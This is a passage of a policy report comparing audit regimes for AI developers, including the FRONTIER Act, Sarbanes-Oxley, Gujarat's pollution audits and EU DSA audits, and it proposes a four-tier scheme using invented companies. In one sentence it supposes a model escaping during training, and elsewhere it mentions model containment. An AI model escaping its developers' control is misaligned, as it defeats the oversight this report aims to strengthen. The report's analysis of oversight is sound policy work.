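### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

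OpenAI supports the bill, which would place the company in the top tier but let it deal with one federal regime instead of several state ones. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, now backs the bill, according to a statement from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases. In Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for further improvements.

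ARI, an advocacy group, objects to the bar on state laws and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The bill does let members of the public report incidents confidentially, and an employee could use that channel, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing that employee. Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three subjects closed to states, but employees in many other states have no similar law.

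The Under Secretary may also lack the money and specialist staff to do the job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries. The new bill does neither, and its fees cover only the cost of registration. The whole top tier depends on the office's ability to judge an IVO's plan, which it would struggle to do without specialists.

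The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in one of them, Energy and Commerce. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

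## What audits of company accounts, factories and online platforms show

The first legal duty for AI developers to hire outside auditors for their safety frameworks begins in Illinois in 2028. Older audit regimes already offer evidence on how heavily audits burden small companies and whether auditors report honestly when their clients choose and pay them.

### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

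The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 requires managers of every listed company to assess its internal controls each year. These are the procedures that keep the company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to test the controls.

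GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes three groups that don't need the outside audit:

- companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that public investors hold) below $75 million;
- companies with a float of $75 million to $700 million and yearly revenue below $100 million;
- "emerging growth" companies with revenue below $1.235 billion, for at most five years.

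To estimate the cost, GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. The median increase was $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for early checks, and $47,000 the year after. The sample isn't representative, and fees are only part of the cost. One biotechnology company expected to pay its auditor an extra $500,000 and spend another $400,000 internally.

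An older study cited by GAO found a much larger jump in fees, of more than 50 percent for companies that became subject to the audit between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 percent for those already subject to it. One likely reason for the smaller increase since then is that in 2007 the body overseeing auditors dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. However, a member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the time auditors spent testing its controls rose from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024.

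These costs grow much more slowly than companies do. In a 2023 survey, companies with revenue above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million a year on internal compliance work, less than twice what companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent. An earlier GAO report, described in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had not yet applied section 404 to small companies, so much of that gap must have come from ordinary audits of their accounts.

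An exemption based on size gives companies a reason to stay small, and they can also avoid the law by leaving the stock market. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded that higher costs had led more small companies to go private, according to Fox News. GAO's 98 companies all crossed the threshold, so their fees can't show how many others stayed below it to keep the exemption. The incentive to stay small should be weaker now, because since 2020 a company whose float passes $75 million has kept its exemption until its revenue reaches $100 million, and $219,000 is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

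The benefits of the outside audit are harder to measure. One sign of bad accounts is a restatement, in which a company corrects figures it has already published. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 4.0 percent of emerging growth companies, which are exempt from the audit, made a material restatement each year. The rate was 2.7 percent for mid-sized companies that needed the audit, but only 2.5 percent for the other exempt companies. The youth of emerging growth companies may therefore explain their errors better than the lack of an audit does.

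Even experienced auditors often miss problems. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34 percent of these companies during the period of the error or the year before. At the other 66 percent, they had approved the controls and revised that opinion only after the problem became public.

Officials and critics disagree about whether the outside audit is worth its cost. In 2011 SEC staff studied companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million and found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting them would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011). Cunningham (2025) told Congress that the law too often puts process ahead of performance and that the outside audit is overdue for reassessment.

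AI audits will probably also cost most in their first years and burden small companies most. But the case for exempting small companies is weaker in AI. If a company with a $50 million float publishes false accounts, its public shareholders can lose at most $50 million on their shares. A small developer's model, such as Pellworth's virus model, could harm people who have never dealt with the company. The SEC's exemption for companies with low revenue is also a poor guide. It suits firms such as biotechnology companies, which may spend years developing a product before selling anything, but in AI it would also cover a well-funded laboratory like Holtbrook.

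Restatements also let researchers count auditors' mistakes, but AI audits have no equivalent. If an auditor wrongly approves Pellworth's weapons test and nobody misuses the model, the mistake may never be discovered.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. Auditors need relevant degrees, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can decertify auditors who submit inaccurate reports.

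But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($510) per audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($850). At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants in the usual system and made several changes for the other 233:

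- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, nearly twice the usual price.
- Outside experts repeated the measurements from a random 20 percent of audit visits.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on their accuracy.

The readings for particulates (soot and dust) show how much auditors had been distorting their reports. The table gives the share of readings that fell just within the legal limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it:

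| | Auditors' reports | Experts' repeat measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
| Changed system | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that most plants narrowly complied, while the experts generally measured much higher pollution. The changes cut the excess of readings just under the legal limit by more than half but did not eliminate it. Auditors also became more accurate about the other pollutants.

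About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again and found lower concentrations of pollutants at the plants with the changed audits. Those plants' managers probably cut pollution because they expected accurate reports to lead to penalties.

More frequent government inspections did not have the same clear effect. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers raised inspections at randomly chosen plants from roughly two to four a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no statistically significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that plant operators weren't worried because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

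The experiment can't show which of the changes to the audits mattered, because the same 233 plants got all of them. Auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer dismiss them, because they feared that an expert would repeat their measurements, or because they could now afford to do the work. Comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus either, since auditors also had more experience by the second year. Testing each change separately would have required at least five groups of about 95 plants each, including one group under the usual system.

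This is still the strongest evidence that conflicts of interest distort audits, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. The same problem could arise in Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat already required auditors to be qualified and limited how long they could work for the same plant, which suggests that such rules aren't enough by themselves. California's AB 1, under which the state would assign evaluators, is closer to Gujarat's new system.

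The effect may not be the same size for AI. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports to hundreds of plants, while a large accounting firm has an international reputation to protect. In Gujarat, an expert could also repeat a pollution measurement within days and compare it with a legal limit. A second auditor could similarly check which version of its model Pellworth tested, but not whether the first auditor was right to call the test adequate, because there is no settled measure of AI risk.

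### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) resembles the AI laws more closely. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether platforms meet dozens of duties, from telling users why their posts were removed to assessing "systemic risks" to children, public health and political debate.

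The DSA has more detailed rules on independence than Illinois. As Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains, auditors can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, can't work for it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses its auditor. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

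These auditors often find violations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives two very different measures of how often:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Negative opinions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |

The first row makes nearly every platform look like a failure, because a few failed duties can lead to a negative overall opinion. Platforms look mostly compliant in the second row, which appears to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG conducts some of these audits, so it has an interest in how they look.

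Results can also change abruptly between rounds. By Zornetta's count, Wikipedia met all 77 duties that applied to it in the first round. By KPMG's count, it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. Wikipedia's compliance may have worsened, or its auditor may have become stricter. KPMG's method may also have exaggerated the change, because it counted a negative verdict on an article of the law against every duty in that article.

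Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY, for example, agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and it used Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. Publishing such definitions lets outsiders challenge them, but an auditor who adopts them without question only checks whether the company follows its own reading of the law.

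*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors treated the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors reported that the platform sorted children from adults "with reasonable accuracy", gave no figure and reached a positive conclusion. TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked the evidence to tell whether users' control over recommendations had worked all year, and reached a less favourable conclusion. This pattern rewards auditors for being vague. The study covers only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may contain better evidence.

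Auditors were most cautious about systemic risk, for which there are no settled benchmarks. Albert found that most checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing its risks, rather than whether it had judged them correctly. For Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk because the European Commission was already investigating and, they argued, might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps, which affect the duties where an independent opinion would be most useful.

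X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did reach conclusions despite an investigation, and some were negative. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert sees this as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X's motive isn't certain, and FTI wasn't always tough on X. It had found that X gave researchers proper access to data, while the Commission preliminarily found that X did not.

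A company can also keep a critical auditor and ignore its findings. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that the auditor FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce the site-wide age checks that EU officials wanted.

Audits of AI developers are likely to have the same problems where the standard is vague. An IVO that has to judge whether Averline's safeguards are adequate could instead check only that Averline has a process for judging them. If AI auditors also stayed silent on matters under investigation, a formal EU case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in could stop OpenAI's auditor from giving an opinion on how well the company contains its models.

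The objection to using a company's own definitions applies less to Illinois, where the audit is mainly meant to check whether a developer follows its own framework. But if Pellworth promises to test a model "promptly", its auditor will still have to define that word or accept Pellworth's definition.

The DSA's audits will soon cover ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. When EY audited YouTube, it compared the recommendation system's code and documentation with what YouTube had told the public, but gave no opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms. An audit of ChatGPT with the same limits could confirm that OpenAI had described its model accurately without judging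 how the model behaves.

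## How duties could be matched to risk and means

The AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes described so far compare as follows:

| Regime | Trigger | Main duty | Assessor | Who pays | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | A tool that outweighs other factors | Yearly bias audit | Outside auditor | Employer or vendor | The public (summary) | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
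| Colorado, from 2027 | A tool that materially influences an important decision | Notices, explanations, records | None | – | The person affected; officials who investigate | Lawsuit, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | A listed use, such as hiring or credit | Conformity assessment | Usually the provider itself | Provider | Officials; the public sees a register entry | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
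| EU, largest models | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | Provider; also outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Provider | AI Office; some public summaries | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US reporting rule proposed in 2024 | Planned run above 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | Quarterly notification | None | Developer | Government | Never took effect |
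| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary early access | Government | Government | Government | None |
| White House accord | Signing it | Audit of internal controls | Outside auditor | Developer | The company's board | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | None | – | The public sees frameworks; the state sees incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
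| California, AB 1405, from 2029 | Selling or carrying out AI audits | Auditors register | State agency | Auditors, through fees | The public sees the register | Removal from the register |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Yearly compliance audit | Outside auditor | Developer | The public and officials see a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
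| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending | Incident reports, compliance audit, adequacy assessment | Outside auditor; licensed IVO | Developer | The public sees redacted reports; officials can see more | Usually up to $1 million a day |

In every row of the table, assessors depend on records or access that a company supplies. Where outsiders audit a company, the company or its vendor normally chooses and pays them. Among the American laws and bills listed, only the FRONTIER Act would have an outsider judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

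The rules on hiring and lending apply to small firms because even a small firm can treat an applicant unfairly. The compute rules apply only to developers with a great deal of money, yet some of their penalties are tiny for such companies. Averline earns about $6.7 billion a year, so the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation, about $1 million, is 0.015 percent of its revenue. A fine at the EU's 3 percent rate would be about $200 million.

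### Models or companies

The Illinois and California laws cover developers based on their models, applying to those that train one with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for basing coverage on the company instead. American law often regulates banks and insurers this way because a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug law starts with the product because a firm can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it.

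Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They distrust compute thresholds partly because of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Counting compute also requires deciding whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and whether a model that keeps learning from its users ever finishes training. Two states could adopt the same threshold but decide these questions differently. Some dangers also have little to do with any one model, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or managers quietly abolishing the committee that watches for sabotage by staff.

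Caputo (2025) notes in defence of compute that governments can use it to predict roughly what a model will be able to do. But Caputo sees growing evidence that the era of ever larger pre-training runs is ending, which would make those predictions less reliable.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-based trigger will miss dangers if powerful abilities spread to firms well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer. This problem could arise soon. Pellworth spends about $200 million a year on AI development, so a $1 billion trigger would exempt it, even though its flagship model's training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. A law could avoid this by covering any company that meets either the spending or the compute threshold, an option that Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open.

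### Revenue or spending

Accountants already audit revenue, so officials can check it easily. Spending on AI development is more open to dispute, because a company could describe a research cluster as equipment for serving customers. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking regulators already handle this by treating companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

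Spending is still a better trigger for these duties than revenue, because a revenue test would miss Holtbrook, which has no sales. Revenue is more useful for setting fees and fines, as long as there is a fixed minimum. Without one, Holtbrook would pay no fine for breaking the law.

### Fixed or adjustable thresholds

Developers can plan around a fixed numerical threshold, and an agency can't reinterpret it to expand its own authority. But if the legislature rarely revisits the threshold, it soon covers the wrong companies. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts the EU, where the Commission can amend the threshold, with California's SB 53, which requires only a yearly reassessment. The Center wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal testing centre, to write and update a definition based on what models can do.

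Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that definitions of that kind give companies a reason not to run tests, since a bad result would bring them under the law. This matters less if officials run the tests themselves.

Spending thresholds also go out of date, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to need fewer changes. If the price of chip time halved, a billion dollars would buy twice as much training, so a company could train a much larger model without crossing the threshold. An agency should therefore be able to raise or lower thresholds, perhaps once a year and with six months' notice.

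### Compliance or adequacy

*Independent Evaluations*, published by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, relays one commenter's argument that audits should be narrow if auditors can be liable for false assurance, with questions as close as possible to yes or no. An auditor would be asked whether Pellworth ran its weapons test, for example, rather than whether the test was good enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) adds that comparing a system with a defined standard is a compelling way to trigger repairs or keep a product off the market.

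Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that compliance is too low a standard. The advocacy group says that over the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them, and that no outside standard prevented this. A compliance audit can't prevent it either, because a developer that weakens its framework also makes the audit easier to pass.

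Officials can turn some questions of adequacy into questions of compliance by setting minimum tests. If they required trials with novices, an auditor would only have to check whether Pellworth had held them. Judging the adequacy of everything else takes scarce experts, who may honestly disagree, so it makes most sense for the developers whose failures could do the most harm.

### Who picks the auditor?

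Companies have fair reasons to choose their own auditors, since they know who understands their systems and whom they can trust with secrets, while an official might send the wrong specialists. But many assessors are small organisations that could become financially dependent on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors.

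Evaluators have proposed stricter rules on conflicts of interest. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. Under its conditions, an AI company may not own or govern the organisations that evaluate it from inside, do other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. The signatories also ask companies to host several such organisations and let them say where they disagree.

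*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be considering an offer from Pellworth while writing the report on it. The standard also can't stop evaluators from worrying that Pellworth won't invite them back.

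Having the state assign auditors removes that last worry, because Pellworth no longer invites them. This approach also has the best evidence, from Gujarat, although the researchers there changed several things at once. However, a government may also favour certain auditors. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, discusses letting a self-regulatory organisation make and enforce rules that all leading developers would have to obey. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to the courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, but the article suggests that careful design of its governance could prevent that.

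### Public or confidential reports

Publishing audit results lets rejected applicants, customers and journalists act on them, and makes it harder for an auditor to be vague. But staff may say less to an auditor whose notes could become public, and a list of unfixed security flaws would help attackers.

These arguments conflict less if officials and the public get different versions of the report. Officials need the unredacted version, which Illinois doesn't clearly give them. The public doesn't need the virus names, but it does need the verdict, every serious breach and a list of what the auditor couldn't see. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly wants evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms of work.

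### Before training, internal use or release

A notice filed before training cannot show what the model will be able to do. A test required before release may come too late, or may never happen if the developer doesn't release the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that never sells its strongest model and uses it to trade on financial markets.

A check before internal use would cover that company. But it could slow research, because engineers constantly try new versions and might argue for weeks about which count as new models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid that argument by having the company report at regular intervals on any worrying abilities in whatever it is training, storing or using. The company would also report whenever it makes a decision likely to increase the danger substantially.

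The three checks don't need the same depth. A two-page notice is enough before training, and a short risk assessment can come before wide internal use. Outside testers can run their longest tests before release.

### Contrasting triggers in China and South Korea

China's duties apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) don't apply to companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The provider does the assessment itself and submits the report, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. *Understanding the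 Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) concludes that filing works as approval before release, since a provider that fails to meet the requirements may be unable to launch. Apps that only call on a model already filed go through a lighter local registration. By October 31, 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), but the public sees only basic details of each. The regulator can take down unfiled services, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes. The system covers cheap chatbots that no compute threshold would reach, but these measures leave out a powerful model that a company keeps for itself. They also require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", so the filings serve political control as well as safety.

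South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, combines a compute threshold with two other conditions. A model must have used at least 10^26 FLOP, be state of the art, and be capable of widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Its developer must then manage risks throughout the model's life, send the ministry documentation within three months and report safety incidents within 24 hours. In January, officials believed that no existing model met all three conditions, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The duties do not apply to large but outdated models, or to an outstanding model that an efficient developer trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) calls the threshold blunt and objects that the law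 burdens companies with paperwork instead of checking how well their systems perform. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, or 0.014 percent of what Pellworth's flagship costs in chip time. Fines will be rare at first because the ministry is generally deferring them for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

### An illustrative scheme with four tiers

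The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A scheme that looked only at giant models would neglect job applicants, and one that looked only at hiring software would ignore biological weapons. The following scheme uses a different trigger for each problem:

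| Tier | Who is covered | Duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Businesses that use AI for ordinary tasks | A one-page record of the tools they use; telling customers when software is answering | Officials, after a complaint |
| 2 | Makers of tools for decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters, whatever their size | Technical documentation and a published yearly bias audit | A registered auditor chosen by the maker; officials repeat one audit in ten |
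| 3 | Developers that train a general-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP, train a model on biological sequences with at least 10^23 FLOP, or spend over $100 million on AI development in any 12 months | Notice before training, a framework with minimum tests, incident reports and a yearly compliance audit | An auditor assigned by the state |
| 4 | Developers that spend, or plan to spend, over $1 billion on AI development in any 12 months | Tier 3 duties, a risk assessment before internal use and an outside adequacy assessment before release | Assessors assigned by the state, working on site |

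The yearly costs below are rough. The amounts for assessing Pellworth and Averline follow Brundage and colleagues' estimates for their second and third levels of assurance. The other amounts are assumptions, with staff time at $40 an hour for the shop, $75 for the software maker and $150 for the two developers.

| | 12-person shop | 40-person maker of hiring software | Pellworth | Averline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
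| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Annual revenue | $1.5 million | $6 million | $110 million | $6.7 billion |
| Outside assessment | None | $40,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Staff time | 20 hours, $800 | 400 hours, $30,000 | 2,333 hours, $350,000 | 20,000 hours, $3 million |
| Total | $800 | $70,000 | $1.35 million | $8 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.05% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.12% |

**The shop** sells cakes and uses a bought chatbot to answer customers' questions. The scheme requires it only to record which chatbot it uses and label the chat window, because rules for users can easily become too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill under which a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The scheme would not prevent the harm if the chatbot wrongly told a customer with an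 allergy that a cake contained no nuts, because nobody would have tested it for that and the shop's record would help only afterwards.

The software maker's tool ranks job applicants for other employers. The audit duty would fall on the maker, so its customers couldn't avoid an audit by giving the ranking slightly less weight, as they can in New York. Customers would have to supply their selection data, and the auditor would publish results for each large customer alongside the combined figures, so readers could see one employer's poor ratio even if the average were good. The audit would still miss discrimination against disabled applicants if few of them state their disability, because the auditor would have no groups to compare.

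Pellworth tells the government about its flagship model before training starts, and an assigned auditor later checks that the company ran the tests in its framework on the version it released. The minimum tests include trials with novices, so the forty multiple-choice questions are no longer enough. The virus model also comes under tier 3, though only just. But Pellworth could pass its audit every year and still release a model with a dangerous ability that neither its framework nor the minimum tests cover.

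**Averline** is planning a billion-dollar training run. Officials hear about it when Averline reserves the chips, and assessors are working in its offices before staff start using the model. The assessors cost less than 1 percent as much as the run. Delay could cost more, since a two-week wait for the assessment would postpone about $38 million of revenue if the model would earn $1 billion a year. The scheme would miss an escape by the model during training, which comes before the first risk assessment. It would also miss any ability that the assessors didn't know how to bring out.

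The companies in the middle bear the largest cost relative to revenue, because Pellworth's audit costs a fifth as much as Averline's, while its revenue is a sixtieth of Averline's. A common fund could reduce the gap. If Averline and Pellworth split the $6 million cost of their outside assessments in proportion to their annual AI spending of $10 billion and $200 million, Pellworth would pay about $118,000. Its total cost would fall to 0.4 percent of revenue, and Averline's would hardly rise. The fund would also keep auditors from depending financially on the company they audit. The software maker would need other help, such as a standard audit template or a grant.

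### A firm just below the threshold

Larkmoor, another invented developer, stops training its model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid tier 3. The chip time costs nearly $140 million at $2 an hour, so the spending test covers Larkmoor anyway. Because that test counts spending over any 12 months, Larkmoor can't avoid it by splitting the bill between December and January. But at $1 an hour, the chip time would cost about $69 million, and neither test would cover Larkmoor as long as it spent less than $31 million on everything else.

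The way officials count spending could make the model less safe. If Larkmoor had spent $99 million and safety work counted towards the limit, it would have a reason to cancel a $2 million safety test. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards that would limit gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk. Leaving safety tests out of the total would help, but Larkmoor might then relabel ordinary research as safety work. It should therefore have to keep records that officials can check.

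Cheap duties can also apply at lower compute thresholds than expensive ones. If every developer above 10^25 FLOP had to send a short notice, Larkmoor would spend perhaps 20 hours and $3,000 on it, and officials would know that the model existed. They could then test it and place it in tier 3 if its abilities matched those of the leading models. This would fix the scheme for general-purpose models, but a biology company that stopped training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP would still not have to send a notice.

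### Too few auditors

A shortage of auditors would do more damage. Suppose eight companies in tier 4 each need ten auditors all year, and 20 companies in tier 3 each need five for four months. Together they need the equivalent of about 113 full-time auditors. If only 60 are available, six companies in tier 4 could take them all.

If the state assigned the specialists, it could at least send them where they matter most, whereas in an open market the richest developers would hire them. Where they matter most depends on more than size. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous abilities, or when its developer is using new kinds of safeguards. A Pellworth model with alarming test results should therefore come before a routine update from Averline.

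The scheme also needs a rule for companies that can't get an auditor in time. A tier 3 company could proceed on a signed self-assessment, with the audit to follow within six months. Tier 4 companies, and any developer whose tests had given alarming results, would have to wait for the audit. Excusing companies altogether, as the EU's Code of Practice does when a developer can't find a suitable evaluator, would remove the check when a new industry most needs it. Blocking every release would punish companies for a shortage of auditors they didn't cause.

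Governments can increase the supply of assessors, but not quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology department, lists quality, skills and access to information among the field's problems. The European think tank interface recommends a clear accreditation scheme, along with grants and competitions to build a market. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend how to license assessors, and its legislators are expected to consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

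Stricter rules on independence would make the shortage of auditors worse at first. Many of the people who best understand the largest models have recently worked for the companies that build them, and they can work as evaluators partly because of the gaps that Bak-Coleman wants to close. A 12-month wait before auditing a former employer, as in California, would still let someone who has just left Averline start auditing Pellworth the next day. The former employee might be too harsh on a competitor, and Pellworth might worry about its secrets, but banning former employees from auditing any developer for a year would leave even fewer people to do the work.
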